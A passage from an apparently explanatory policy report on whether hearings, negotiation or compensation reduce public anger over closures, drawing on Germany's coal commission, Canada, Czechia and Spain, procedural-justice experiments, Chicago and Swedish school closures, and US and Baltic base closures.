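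Several blocs each held more than a quarter of the seats, so a compromise was always likely. The final report recommended:

- ending coal power by 2038 at the latest, with a review in 2032 of whether 2035 was possible
- closing 12 of the 43 gigawatts of coal capacity by 2022 and leaving no more than 17 by 2030
- spending €40 billion on the lignite regions over 20 years
- paying electricity users up to €2 billion a year if the phase-out raised prices
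- compensating plant owners, with the amounts left to later negotiation.

Environmental groups got early closures and a statement that saving the Hambach Forest was "desirable". The regions and companies got money and a late end date. Villages in the path of the mines got only a proposal for dialogue.

In January 2019, 27 members voted for the report and one against. The dissenter, Hannelore Wodtke, represented Lusatian residents near the mines and objected that the report did not protect their villages. Four of the members who voted in favor attached a separate statement rejecting the 2038 phase-out date as too late. Nearly all members therefore preferred this deal to no deal, even though some disagreed with the date.

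### What the government kept and what it changed

The report was only advice, so the federal government and parliament still made the decisions. Parliament passed two laws in the summer of 2020. The Coal Phase-Out Act kept the 2038 end date and the regular reviews. The Structural Strengthening Act kept the €40 billion, with up to €14 billion for state and local projects and up to €26 billion for federal ones. Lusatia was to receive 43% of the state and local money. The commission had also wanted the government to track how many industrial jobs the regions lost and how many suitable ones replaced them, but Radtke and David found no such monitoring data.

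The government changed several terms that mattered to the environmental side. The commission had envisaged a fairly steady decline in lignite capacity, but the law left many of the largest closures until the end of the 2020s and the 2030s. The commission had also recommended a negotiated settlement to keep new coal plants from opening, but a large one, Datteln 4, began operating in May 2020. Shortly before the final vote, a parliamentary committee added a clause declaring the Garzweiler II mine in the Rhineland necessary for the energy supply. Thomas Schomerus, a law professor and judge, argued that the clause relied on false assumptions and did not properly weigh the interests of nearby residents.

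The law also promised €4.35 billion to the two big lignite companies, RWE and LEAG. The campaign group Parents for Future (2020) complained to the European Commission that the economics ministry had published none of the calculations behind these sums, despite requests and lawsuits. The Bischofferode miners had made a similar complaint in 1993 about the Treuhand's sale papers.

Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, judged that little remained of the environmental groups' already modest gains. The German commission's members had traded one term for another, but the government could keep the terms it liked and revise the rest. A package rule like the American one might have protected those gains. In all four countries covered by *Comparing coal commissions*, the fourth being Chile, governments changed or failed to carry out some of the advice they received.

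### Why agreement in the room did not end the dispute

*Wie legitim ist der Kohlekompromiss?* (Löw Beer, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) assessed the commission's input, throughput and output legitimacy using documents and interviews with 14 of the 28 members or their deputies. *Legitimizing sustainability transitions through stakeholder participation* (Radtke and Löw Beer, 2024) combined 14 interviews with meeting minutes and rated the commission's democratic legitimacy as only "moderate". The two papers seem to share their interviews, so they are better read as one body of evidence.

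Commission members differed widely in expertise, political experience and staff, and the commission did nothing to compensate. A national industry association, for example, has specialists in electricity markets, while a village representative may have none. Löw Beer and colleagues criticized the commission for favoring certain members' positions and leaving responsibilities unclear.

The interviews also showed that a small, informal group conducted much of the final negotiation. Radtke and Löw Beer considered the quality of debate low. Hauenstein's team, which interviewed 18 members, judged the process somewhat more favorably. According to Coal Transitions' summary of the team's findings, the meetings gave opponents a safe place to build trust, but the recommendations came from tough bargaining that some members dominated. People may need privacy to explore a compromise that their own supporters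 would attack, and Ngo Thuy reports that leaks from the chairs' private meetings caused heated arguments. But privacy also made it hard for the public to understand why the commission had chosen 2038.

The government influenced the result from the start. It selected the members, wrote the mandate, staffed the secretariat and sent officials to the meetings. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability, the government's low climate ambitions and its wish to limit its own costs made it harder for the commission to serve the common good. The commission was formally independent, but members knew that a proposal the government disliked might never become law.

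Löw Beer and colleagues think the dispute continued partly because the government used the commission to avoid taking full responsibility for its own choices. Ministers often defended their laws by citing the commission's agreement, even on points where the laws departed from it, and opponents could not hold the commission to account because it had dissolved. Residents also had little part in the commission's work or in drafting the laws. Löw Beer speculates that this is why the coal regions disliked a compromise that brought them so much money.

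In April 2019, Reitzenstein and Popp had predicted further conflict for a simpler reason. The report was vague about which plants would close after 2022 and how much their owners would receive, so each side could sign it and then resume the fight over the details. Both explanations fit what happened. Interviews with members are good evidence of how the commission worked, but they cannot show whether people outside it objected to the procedure, the late phase-out date or the loss of coal itself.

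### Lusatia and the Rhineland

Radtke and David's comparison of the two main lignite regions gives a better outside view. They interviewed 25 people there in 2020 and 2021, reviewed 22 earlier studies and held a workshop with nine experts. Most interviewees were officials, politicians or members of civic organizations, so the interviews do not measure what ordinary residents thought.

In Lusatia, people described the phase-out as a repeat of the 1990s, when the region's coal industry shed tens of thousands of jobs after reunification. Only about 8,000 coal jobs were left, plus some 16,000 that depended on them. A former mine worker spoke of a "German unity trauma" and said people feared the whole region would collapse. Money did not remove this fear, and one interviewee pointed out that a new police academy was no use to an excavator operator, who could not teach there. Some thought voters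 would have rejected the phase-out in a referendum, while others welcomed a fixed date because it gave them time to prepare.

People in the Rhenish district also worried about jobs, but they mostly accepted the phase-out and argued about how to manage it. The district is more densely populated than Lusatia, has many other employers and is close to large cities. Residents also had more chances to take part. From 2020 the district's development agency held online discussions, workshops and public forums on how to use the regional money, and in 2021 it adopted a charter on public participation. Radtke and David found that local authorities, civic groups and local traditions received more recognition there than in Lusatia.

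The paper reports no comparable program in Lusatia, though some Lusatian politicians described talks held in every municipality during the negotiations. A local roundtable also seems to have helped. One politician credited it with changing the region's mood and claimed that half the population now supported the phase-out.

Neither region had much say in the decision itself. The Rhenish program began only after the commission had finished, so residents could influence how the money was spent but not the closure date. Many interviewees there still felt badly informed or even deceived, especially about a planned power line that some suspected would carry coal power.

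Radtke and David argue that more local involvement would have improved the process in Lusatia. That is plausible, but their comparison cannot show how much difference it would have made, because the Rhineland also had a stronger economy and no memory of the Treuhand years. Opinion in the two regions may not have differed much. In a survey they cite that included 500 people from each region, 56% of Lusatians and 59% of Rhinelanders expected the phase-out to benefit health.

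### The German coal exit in 2026

The end date has since moved, but only in the Rhineland. The coalition that took office in December 2021 wanted to bring the exit forward, "ideally" to 2030, and in October 2022 RWE agreed with the federal and state governments to stop burning lignite by then. The agreement spared five villages but let RWE demolish the hamlet of Lützerath. Police removed hundreds of protesters from the hamlet in January 2023. In Lusatia, the legal deadline remained 2038. *From carbon democracy to post-fossil capitalism?* (Haas, Herberg and Löw Beer, 2022) describes how the conflict sharpened after the 2020 law, as right-wing populist opposition to giving up coal at all grew.

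Even the 2030 date now looks less certain. In August 2026 the economics ministry missed the deadline for its report on the Rhenish exit (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/Wirtschaftsministerium*, 2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirtschaftsministerium* (2026) attributes the delay to slow planning of the gas plants meant to fill gaps in supply, and Voogt reports that this has put the timetable in doubt (*Geplanter Ausstieg im Jahr 2030 wackelt*, 2026). In September the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, insisted that the phase-out stands (*Reiche hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 in NRW fest*, 2026). But the government will not decide until 2027 whether to keep three RWE units in reserve from 2030 (Seyfferth, *Braunkohleausstieg 2030*, 2026).

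The national date is also under review. *Fahrplan für den Ausstieg aus fossilen Energien* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the cabinet adopted a plan for leaving fossil fuels that includes examining a coal exit in 2035. The commission had scheduled that review for 2032. Mainstream politicians still argue about dates and replacement plants, but hardly any propose keeping coal indefinitely.

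### Canada asked communities what they needed

In 2016 Canada's government announced that conventional coal power would end by 2030. In 2018, with the date already set, it appointed a task force to advise on help for the workers and communities affected. The task force, led by a union president and an environmental advocate, met workers, local leaders and residents in coal towns in four provinces. Its recommendations included pensions to bridge the years before retirement and local centers to help people find work.

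For *Scaling just transitions*, Gürtler, Löw Beer and Herberg (2021) interviewed members of the Canadian and German commissions and found that the Canadian task force was more committed to learning what communities needed and passing it on to the government. The German commission relied on broad representation of interests and on public spending to make the phase-out acceptable. Of the four countries in *Comparing coal commissions*, only Canada involved workers and citizens directly, and only its commission aimed for a balance of men and women and sought to involve First Nations.

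Canadians had a say in the terms of closure, but the date was already set. Experiments would have to test whether such a hearing reduces anger, but it at least avoided asking people about a decision the government had already made. Canada also had an easier task because coal supplied less than a tenth of its electricity, compared with more than a third of Germany's.

The Canadian government promised a law based on the task force's advice, but in 2021 the German science news service idw reported that it had not yet passed. In 2022 Canada's environment commissioner, who audits federal policy, found the government unprepared to support the workers and communities affected. Parliament passed the Canadian Sustainable Jobs Act in 2024. It requires plans and an advisory council but does not guarantee money for particular towns. Communities in Canada had more say than those in Germany, but a weaker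 promise of funds.

### The Czech commission let the coal industry keep control

The Czech government modeled its coal commission on Germany's, according to oEnergetice.cz's *Czech coal commission*. The commission met from 2019 to 2021 and had 19 members. It was supposed to advise the government, but two serving ministers chaired it. The other members came from mining and energy companies, unions, environmental groups and local communities, among others.

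In *Deliberate destabilization on trial*, Černoch, Hronová and Lehotský (2026) judged the commission on four aspects of procedural justice: how members were selected, how well interests were balanced, how properly members could deliberate, and how much the public could see. They called the process "blatantly procedurally unjust" because the government appointed members at its own discretion, the membership leaned toward industry, and the schedule left too little time for serious discussion. In their view, these flaws let the coal companies keep control of the outcome.

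In late 2020 the commission recommended ending coal in 2038, but without a consensus. Coal Transitions' *Czech Coal Commission* reports that environmental members voted for an earlier date, while coal interests thought 2038 matched market forecasts of when coal would stop being profitable. The industry was therefore giving up little. Greenpeace and an alliance of other environmental groups then left, complaining in Greenpeace's *Why the ecological organizations left the Czech Coal Commission* that the industry minister had held the vote without a proper study of the social, economic and climate effects and had allowed no vote on any scenario but his own. This is one side's account, but it is consistent with Černoch and colleagues' findings. The next government rejected the recommended date and aimed for 2033.

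Černoch and colleagues conclude that commissions need a rigorous procedure to reduce the coal industry's influence on policy. The German case complicates this conclusion, because Germany's commission was more balanced than the Czech one and bargained more openly, yet it also chose 2038 as the phase-out date. Its fairer procedure seems to have affected who accepted the deal more than the date itself. German environmental groups signed the report and stated their objections, while the Czech groups walked out.

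### What the agreement cost, and who paid

Environmental members defended their votes by arguing that they had broken a political blockade. The record partly supports them. Several earlier attempts to restrict coal had failed, and Hauenstein's team found that the commission changed the question from whether to leave coal to how to leave it, which prepared the way for the 2030 plan. No federal government has since abandoned the phase-out.

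Part of this might have happened anyway. The price of carbon permits in the European Union rose from under €10 per ton in early 2018 to more than €80 in 2022, which made lignite much less profitable. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024 without such a commission, largely because of carbon pricing, although it had few miners left by then. Coal's defenders in Germany were better organized and might have won exemptions or subsidies if nobody had persuaded them to accept an end date.

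Critics reply that the commission bought the agreement of those who could block a phase-out. In a 2021 presentation, Hauenstein, Braunger and colleagues concluded that state governments and established companies would accept one only in return for high compensation. *Analysis of Just Transition Agreements and the Role of Coal Commissions* (2022) adds that the influence of these governments and companies prevented a faster exit. The €40 billion for the regions came to about €2 million for each of the roughly 20,000 jobs in lignite mines and power plants, though it was not meant only for those workers.

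Miners and mining towns have a claim to help when the state closes their industry for everyone's benefit, and Spain's coal agreement was built around such help. Germany's payments to power companies are harder to defend, because the government did not show how it had calculated them and some of the plants might soon have become unprofitable anyway. The objection is strongest for residents of threatened villages, taxpayers, and young people, who will live longest with the climate damage. These groups had no seat, or too little influence, and bore the consequences of what others had agreed to. Some young people challenged the country's climate law in court, and in 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The ruling did not concern the coal law, but it forced the government to tighten the targets that the coal compromise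 had been designed to meet.

Nobody has yet shown whether the commission limited lasting distrust. The studies available so far support a narrower conclusion, shared by Hauenstein's team, that a commission works best when politicians have already committed to the closure and ask it to negotiate the terms. Canada did this. In Germany in 2018, no governing party was willing to set an early date, so without the commission the deadlock would probably have lasted several more years.

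## Does a hearing reduce anger when the closure goes ahead anyway?

The people deciding on a closure often hold hearings and then go ahead anyway. The American base commissions took only a few bases off their lists after hearings, and residents of the Rhenish coal district could discuss how to spend public money but not when the mines would shut. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that a hearing is worth holding even for those who lose, because people accept a bad outcome more readily if somebody has listened to them. Experiments partly support this. A hearing usually makes a decision seem fairer, but it does much less to make people accept it.

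### Why being heard might matter

The claim that a hearing reduces anger comes from research on courts. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared trials in which each side presents its own case with trials in which the judge investigates. People generally thought trials were fairer when the parties presented their own cases, even though someone else still decided the result. Thibaut and Walker thought this was because presenting a case gives people some influence over the result.

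The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler stressed a different reason in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People care about their standing in a group, and an official who hears them out treats them as members whose views count. If so, a hearing could reduce anger even when the closure goes ahead.

A hearing held after the decision can separate the two explanations. It offers no influence, so it should help only if people also value the respect. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) by giving 179 undergraduates a scheduling task with a goal for how much work to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The researchers also varied whether the students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information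 or none.

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it lower, but still higher than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control over the goal explained only part of the benefit of speaking, so people seem to value both influence and respect. Students also rated the procedure as fairer when they received relevant information.

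These students had little to lose, whereas a teacher whose school closes may lose a career. The experiment also measured how fair the procedure seemed just afterward, not whether anyone stayed angry.

Giving people a say can also backfire. Robert Folger and colleagues found in *Effects of Voice and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979) that people who had a say could react worse to a poor outcome than people who had none, if they learned that others also thought the outcome unfair. In a town about to lose its main employer, nearly everyone hears from neighbors that the closure is unfair.

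### Seeming fair is not the same as being accepted

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016), by Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, political scientists in Sweden, presents the strongest challenge to the theory. It points out that the theory holds only if a better procedure makes people think the decision fairer and this in turn makes them more willing to accept it. Researchers had mostly studied one of these steps at a time. Of 500 journal articles the team surveyed, only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those measured acceptance of the decision.

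The team therefore ran 27 experiments that measured both steps. In 18 of them, people read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools, and learned who had made it and how. The other nine took place in high schools. Researchers gave each class about $290 and had it choose between donating the money to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. They varied how the class decided, such as whether students discussed the options first. In every experiment, participants stated their preferred outcome beforehand and later rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

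The table converts some of the results to a scale from 0 to 100. The last row comes from an additional experiment with a random sample of Swedish adults.

| Change in procedure | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance | Effect of getting the preferred outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students discuss the options before experts decide | +16.6 | +1.5 | +17.7 |
| Students discuss the options before a class vote | −3.8 | +1.4 | +36.4 |
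| Residents, not experts, decide on religious symbols | +28.5 | +9.7 | +39.7 |
| Residents, not the council, decide on a begging ban | +12.3 | +2.4 | +41.6 |

The experiment in the top row comes closest to a closure hearing, because people had their say and then someone else decided. Having a say made the decision seem clearly fairer but barely changed acceptance. But the experiment had only 118 students, so it can't rule out an effect on acceptance of up to about 10 points.

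In the 27 experiments reported by Esaiasson and colleagues, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by an average of 33 points, while the procedure raised it by 4. That gap is much wider than their description of the outcome effect as about twice that of the procedure. The outcome had a statistically significant effect in all 27 experiments, but the procedure did in only seven. People also judged the same procedure as fairer when they liked its result. This helps explain why surveys find such a close link between perceived fairness and acceptance, and why that link is a poor guide to what a better hearing would achieve.

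The average somewhat understates the effect of procedure, because some of the experiments varied details that few people may care about, such as whether voters or a lottery picked the representatives. Most also compared one reasonable procedure with another. The effect was larger in an experiment that tested an unfair procedure. When the experimenters made a class vote again after the option the experimenters favored had lost, acceptance was 13.5 points lower than in classes where the experimenters stayed neutral. That difference was more than half the effect of the outcome in the same experiment. Rigging a procedure may therefore hurt a decider more than improving an already decent one would help.

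### The reply from defenders of participation

In *Process vs. Outcome?*, Werner and Marien (2020) objected to critics judging participation by comparing losers with winners, since losers will nearly always be less content. An official choosing a procedure needs to know whether losers would think better of it than of the usual one. In all 12 experiments that Werner and Marien examined, with 5,352 participants in the Netherlands and Sweden, people rated a participatory process as fairer than a decision by representatives, even when they disliked the outcome.

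The reply is weaker than it first appears, because nine of the 12 experiments were Esaiasson's own and the analysis covers perceived fairness, not acceptance. Esaiasson agrees that procedures can improve perceived fairness. Participants in the three new experiments also judged something more powerful than a hearing. They read and heard about a forum of 40 randomly chosen residents whose preferred plan the municipality then carried out.

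Two of those new experiments are especially relevant to closures. Both involved a choice between police officers and social workers, but one was about how to spend extra money and the other about what to cut. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* shows that the forum raised perceived fairness by 24 points out of 100 in the spending experiment but by only 7 in the cuts experiment. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to this gap. If the pattern is general, though, participation helps less with cuts, such as closures, than with new spending.

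Defenders have a better argument about trust. Lind and Tyler concluded in 1988 that procedures affect attitudes toward authorities more than attitudes toward particular outcomes, and Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust over time. *Losers' Consent in Changing Welfare States* (2022) offers some evidence from a survey that questioned the same people three times about public services. Poor service lowered political trust, but less among people who felt they could make themselves heard. The survey concerned voice in the everyday running of services, which may not protect trust when a service is about to close.

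### Parents in a Swedish suburb

Real school closures are a harder test than hypothetical ones. *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2016) followed a dispute in a wealthy Swedish municipality that the researchers call Suburbia. Shortly after the 2010 election, the local government proposed reorganizing its schools to save money, which affected nearly 700 children. After months of protest, it settled on a compromise that spared some of the schools. The researchers surveyed 214 parents who had signed a petition against the plan, once before the decision in January 2011 and again in March.

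Before the decision, 95% of the parents disliked the plan. Afterwards 47% were satisfied, roughly the share whose own school had escaped closure. The satisfied parents became happier with local democracy, while the others' views of it hardly changed. All the parents had watched the same politicians follow the same process, yet the satisfied parents rated those politicians 1.7 points higher than the dissatisfied parents did, on a ten-point scale, for listening, explaining themselves and trying to meet people's wishes.

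For privacy reasons, the researchers did not record which parents' schools had survived, so they used satisfaction as a substitute. Believing that the politicians had listened may itself have made parents more satisfied. But the result fits the experiments, and it suggests that the people a hearing is supposed to reconcile to a closure are the least likely to believe that anyone listened.

### Chicago closes 50 schools

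Chicago's school closures in 2013 involved far more people and far more hearings. The district had a large deficit and many half-empty buildings. The Chicago Board of Education made the decision. Mayor Rahm Emanuel had appointed all seven of its members, so residents could not vote them out.

In February the district named 129 schools it might close. It then held meetings around the city that, by its own count, drew about 20,000 people. In March the district's chief executive, Barbara Byrd-Bennett, proposed 54 closures. State law required two community meetings and a formal hearing for each school on her list. The hearing officers, many of them retired judges, objected to about a dozen of the closures. In May Byrd-Bennett withdrew four, and the board approved the other 50.

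About 7% of the formal list thus changed after the hearings on it. The process looks more responsive when counted from February, since 75 of the 129 schools were dropped from consideration before March. But the district had never proposed to close all 129, and there is no way to tell how many of the 75 were spared because of the meetings.

The political scientist Sally Nuamah studied how people experienced school closures. In *How Targeted Citizens Fight Back*, Nuamah (2023) writes that school districts helped residents take part, partly because the districts wanted to be seen collecting the community's views. This help also made it easier for residents to protest. According to the philanthropy website Giving Compass, parents in Chicago and Philadelphia told their districts that the closures were destroying institutions that held neighborhoods together and that their children felt undervalued.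 If Lind and Tyler are right that people want a hearing to show that they are respected, the hearings had to overcome the disrespect that the closures conveyed.

*The Cost of Participating while Poor and Black* (Nuamah, 2020) draws on interviews and other qualitative evidence gathered over several years in two large cities, where nearly 90% of those affected by mass school closures were Black and had low incomes. Participants felt they had gained civic skills and confidence in their abilities, but they came away with a worse opinion of politics and less desire to take part again, even if they had saved their school. Nuamah calls this "collective participatory debt". Her later book, *Who Wins and Who Loses in the Era of Mass School Closures* (2023), adds that targeted communities lose faith in the political process over the long term because lasting change seems out of reach.

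It makes sense that even winners would resent the experience. They had given up months of evenings to keep a school that families elsewhere kept without effort, and the district could propose closing it again. Losing such fights repeatedly may be worse. In *The Effect of Losing Repeatedly on Loser's Consent*, Kern, Muradova and Marien ask whether having a say still consoles people who keep losing, which one-time experiments cannot answer.

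Nuamah's evidence does not show that the hearings themselves caused the disillusionment, because it does not include a comparison with similar parents whose schools closed without hearings. Many of these neighborhoods had also lost other services over the years, which may have contributed. People can distrust a process and still work to change who runs it. In *Close to Home* (2021), Nuamah and Thomas Ogorzalek found that people living near the closed schools became more politically active and turned against the mayor. In 2021 Illinois passed a law to replace Chicago's appointed board with an elected one, a change that many opponents of the closures had wanted.

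### Saving a school does not undo the damage

Swedish election results suggest that the resentment felt by Chicago's successful protesters is not limited to a few exhausted activists. *Outcome Isn't Everything* (Gren and Leuschner, 2024) studied 599 schools that municipalities proposed to close between 2002 and 2018. The municipalities closed 382 of them and kept the rest open, often after protests. For each school, the study compared the leading party's vote in the surrounding precinct with its vote in the rest of the municipality, before and after the proposal.

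The party lost about 1.1 percentage points near schools that closed and still lost about 0.8 points near schools where it dropped the plan, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was still visible up to 12 years later near the schools that closed. Near those that stayed open, it was clear at the first election, but the later estimates are too uncertain to show whether it lasted.

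Gren and Leuschner think voters treat a proposed closure as a sign of what the party wants to do. A family that has just fought off a closure has reason to expect another attempt. The study measures votes rather than trust, and cannot separate towns that held good hearings from towns that held bad ones. But it counts against the idea that a decider can propose a long list of closures, listen, remove a few names and leave the spared communities grateful.

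Naming institutions early can alarm communities whose institutions are later dropped from the list, which is a reason to hold some of the discussion before naming any. Chicago's list of 129 schools alarmed 75 communities whose schools did not end up on the March list. In 1991, under the American base-closure law, the Pentagon instead took comments on its criteria before it drew up a list. Nobody has tested whether discussing criteria first reduces anger, and residents may pay little attention until they see their own school's name.

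### What separates a useful hearing from a harmful one

The timing of a hearing is the condition with the clearest experimental support. Lind, Kanfer and Earley showed that people consider a procedure fairer when they speak before the decision. Speaking early can also change the result. Uba, in *Persuadiendo a los políticos para que no cierren escuelas*, found that Swedish schools were more likely to stay open when the letters defending them were better reasoned. This does not prove that the arguments persuaded anyone, because parents with a stronger case may have written better letters. A hearing that rewards skilled advocates also risks favoring educated neighborhoods.

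It also helps if people believe the decision-maker listened. In an experiment on immigration policy, Esaiasson and colleagues told some of 975 Swedes that politicians had followed a public debate closely before deciding, and others that there had been no significant debate. Those told that the politicians had followed a debate were 1.2 points more willing to comply on a ten-point scale, and their trust in the politicians was higher by the same amount. Getting the outcome they preferred raised people's willingness to comply by 3.1 points and their trust by 3.3. The effects of listening are worthwhile, but the researchers told participants that the politicians had listened, whereas parents in Suburbia had to judge that for themselves.

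The evidence that giving reasons helps is weaker. Participants who read that the politicians had both listened and explained themselves were no more willing to comply than those who read only that they had listened. The experiment did not test explanations alone, and participants read that the politicians had given reasons but not what the reasons were. Published figures that residents can check may have a different effect. They helped Connecticut defend its submarine base in 2005, and the lack of them angered the miners at Bischofferode, but these are individual cases in which many other factors were involved.

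Visible changes to the plan have had mixed results. They please the people whose institution survives, as the compromise in Suburbia probably did, but Gren and Leuschner's results suggest that even those people may hold the original proposal against the party that made it. No study described here has tested whether sparing one school makes people who lose their own feel better. They could take it as proof that the hearings were genuine or that the other school had better connections.

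Two further conditions are inferences. Deciders should probably say at the start what a hearing can still change. If the closure is settled, they can ask about its timing, the transfer of students or the use of the building, as Canada's coal task force did when it consulted towns about support rather than the end date. If Folger is right, inviting people to argue against a settled closure may leave them angrier than holding no hearing, because they can speak but cannot influence the decision. The public sessions on Pennsylvania's Mansfield campus run this risk, because the university must deliver its plan for winding down the campus before they begin.

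Nuamah's interviews also suggest that decision-makers should limit the time and effort residents must spend taking part. One well-prepared hearing takes an evening, but residents who must attend many, knowing that a board they did not elect will probably vote for the closure anyway, may come to feel that the district used their time to make its decision look fair.

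## How much of the backlash depends on money rather than procedure?

Hearings seem to do little to make people accept a closure, so the closures that pass quietly may do so because the people they hurt received money or soon found work. A shipyard worker who moves to a new job at similar pay has less to be angry about, regardless of who closed the yard or how they decided. If this explanation is right, the American base closures caused little lasting anger mainly because the towns recovered, and the published criteria and hearings mattered much less.

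### How American towns fared after losing a base

In *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures*, Hooker and Knetter (2001) found that income per person in affected counties hardly changed on average after closures between 1971 and 1994, though towns that lose a base usually expect disaster. Counties lost the jobs that moved away with the troops but few others. Forecasts of the damage depend heavily on the multiplier, which is the total number of jobs a county loses for each job that leaves the base. Multipliers in the study were mostly below one, much lower than forecasters typically assumed. The Congressional Research Service suggests that local businesses can depend on bases less than it appears, because bases may buy their supplies from outside the area and people stationed there may spend their pay on the base.

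Many of the lost jobs were also replaced. GAO, the congressional auditor, estimated in 2005 that the four rounds from 1988 to 1995 had eliminated nearly 130,000 jobs on bases, and that new jobs had made up for about 72% of them, according to Fedweek's *Base Closings Cost Nearly 130,000 Jobs*. The estimate leaves out any jobs lost elsewhere in the towns. Of the 62 affected communities GAO examined, 69% had unemployment no higher than the national average, and 48% had faster income growth than average.

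Rural areas did worse. The Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service studied 83 counties that lost a military base and found that a third never regained as many civilian jobs as they had lost. On average, the rural counties in the study grew more slowly than the urban ones and than rural counties in general.

By 2002 the federal government had also spent $1.9 billion helping the towns, or roughly $15,000 for each job lost on a base. It paid for redevelopment plans, and Congress let it hand over land for almost nothing.

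The commissions can't explain much of the recovery, because Hooker and Knetter's data begin 17 years before the first commission met. Although the economic effects were mild, Congress fought the closures of the 1970s so hard that it nearly stopped them. Legislators and residents react to a closure when they hear about it, years before anyone can know whether the jobs will come back. A good recovery may therefore explain why anger fades, but not why members of Congress accepted the commissions' lists.

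### Closures without aid in the Baltic states

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia withdrew its forces from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, deciding largely by itself which bases to leave and when. The withdrawal agreements of 1994 gave the surrounding communities no compensation. Troops left buildings in disrepair and toxic waste in the ground, and some soldiers sold the equipment for their own profit.

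Krumins and Zhukov (2026), in *Local Political Economy of Foreign Military Withdrawal*, traced what happened next in more than 1,200 localities. They estimated the effects in three ways:

- A dose-response model relates conditions in each locality to the number of bases it had lost by then.
- A difference-in-differences model compares localities that lost at least one base with those that lost none.
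- A staggered version of that model lines up localities by the year of their first closure and estimates a separate effect for each year before and after it.

The staggered model also checks whether the localities were already drifting apart before the closures, and it found no significant sign of this.

In the first two models, a closure reduced the local population by 4,600 to 6,300 people and the average firm's workforce by 26% to 36%. Turnout rose by about 0.7 percentage points, and the vote for pro-Russian parties, which mostly opposed integration with the West or wanted more rights for Russian speakers, rose by 2.5 to 2.9 points. In the staggered model, employment fell sharply and then partly recovered, while the population kept shrinking. The political effects varied in size, but they appeared in both local and national elections and lasted through several of them.

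The results for Estonia are unreliable. One estimate implies that losing a large base raised the pro-Russian vote by about 110 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimates for Latvia and Lithuania, which show increases of roughly 2.5 to 4 points, are better evidence.

Krumins and Zhukov calculate that changes in the number of eligible voters account for about 54% of the increase in pro-Russian votes in these places. They attribute the rest to residents who changed their minds or became more likely to vote. Many of the people hurt most could not vote, because Estonia and Latvia had denied automatic citizenship to Soviet-era settlers, including many base workers.

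Losing a large base, which had employed many local people, raised the pro-Russian vote by about 4 points, whereas losing a smaller one had little or no effect. Residents had no say in either case, so a difference in procedure can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that the size of the economic loss matters. Procedure may still matter too, since a fair hearing might have reduced the anger in the towns that lost most.

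Krumins and Zhukov contrast their findings with the muted effects in the United States, where the government provided aid and moved personnel to other domestic bases. The aid and the strength of the surrounding economy probably mattered more to the towns than the transfers did, because a local shop loses about the same business whether the soldiers move to another domestic base or leave the country.

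We can't determine from this contrast how much the American procedure contributed, because almost everything else differed too. American towns had published criteria and hearings, but they also had federal money and a working market economy. Baltic towns had none of these, and they lost their bases while a planned economy was collapsing. Baltic towns also had parties that could turn a local grievance into a vote about relations with Russia. The American studies mostly measure jobs and income, while the Baltic study also covers votes.

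### Spain's coal agreement

Spain combined money with negotiation in 2018, when a new Socialist government set out to close most of the country's remaining coal mines. The European Union had already made further subsidies conditional on closing uncompetitive mines by the end of that year. Teresa Ribera, the ecological transition minister, reached an agreement in October to close 28 mines after six weeks of talks with unions, mining companies and provincial governments. IndustriAll Europe's *Just Transition Agreement* (2025) lists the unions CCOO, UGT and USO and the coal industry's association among the parties.

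The government promised €250 million for the period from 2019 to 2027. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners would receive €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and could retrain. Their towns would get money for new businesses and for restoring the land. The total came to about €150,000 for each of the 1,677 jobs at stake, far less than the roughly €2 million per job that Germany promised its lignite regions.

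A national election followed in April 2019. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare the Socialist vote in 108 coal municipalities and 416 others in the same provinces (Asturias, León and Teruel) over five elections from 2008 to 2019. The two groups moved in parallel until 2016, but in 2019 the Socialists gained 1.8 percentage points more in the coal municipalities, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. By comparison, an earlier study found that the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where a company had moved jobs abroad.

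The coal municipalities had long favored the Socialists, so a national recovery for the party might simply have been stronger there. But the result held when the researchers matched places with similar Socialist votes in 2016. Governments can evidently close a town's main industry without losing votes there, at least in the short run.

It is harder to establish whether the money or the negotiation made the difference. The Socialists' gains were not largest in the municipalities with the most miners, which suggests that voters were not mainly rewarding the payments to miners. But the figures on where miners lived came from the 2011 census, and the test leaves out the money for towns, which could have won over residents who had never worked in a mine.

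The argument that negotiation reduced the backlash rests on differences in union membership. Bolet and colleagues found that the Socialists gained about 1.7 percentage points more in the coal municipalities of Asturias than in those of León and Teruel. About 31% of mining workers in Asturias belonged to a union, compared with around 20% in the other two provinces. The researchers had no membership figures for individual municipalities, so they could only compare one province with two others, and Asturias could differ from those in many other ways. With controls for local conditions, the result is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

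The researchers also interviewed 11 negotiators and observers. A union representative described holding local assemblies to explain the talks and the final terms. Union and business negotiators said they had wanted a later closing date but respected the minister's honesty about it. They also said the payments to workers and the money for towns were crucial to winning their support. Union support may have persuaded voters, but it depended partly on the money. Bolet and colleagues call their evidence on the causes "suggestive" and ask for studies that test the financial and procedural parts separately.

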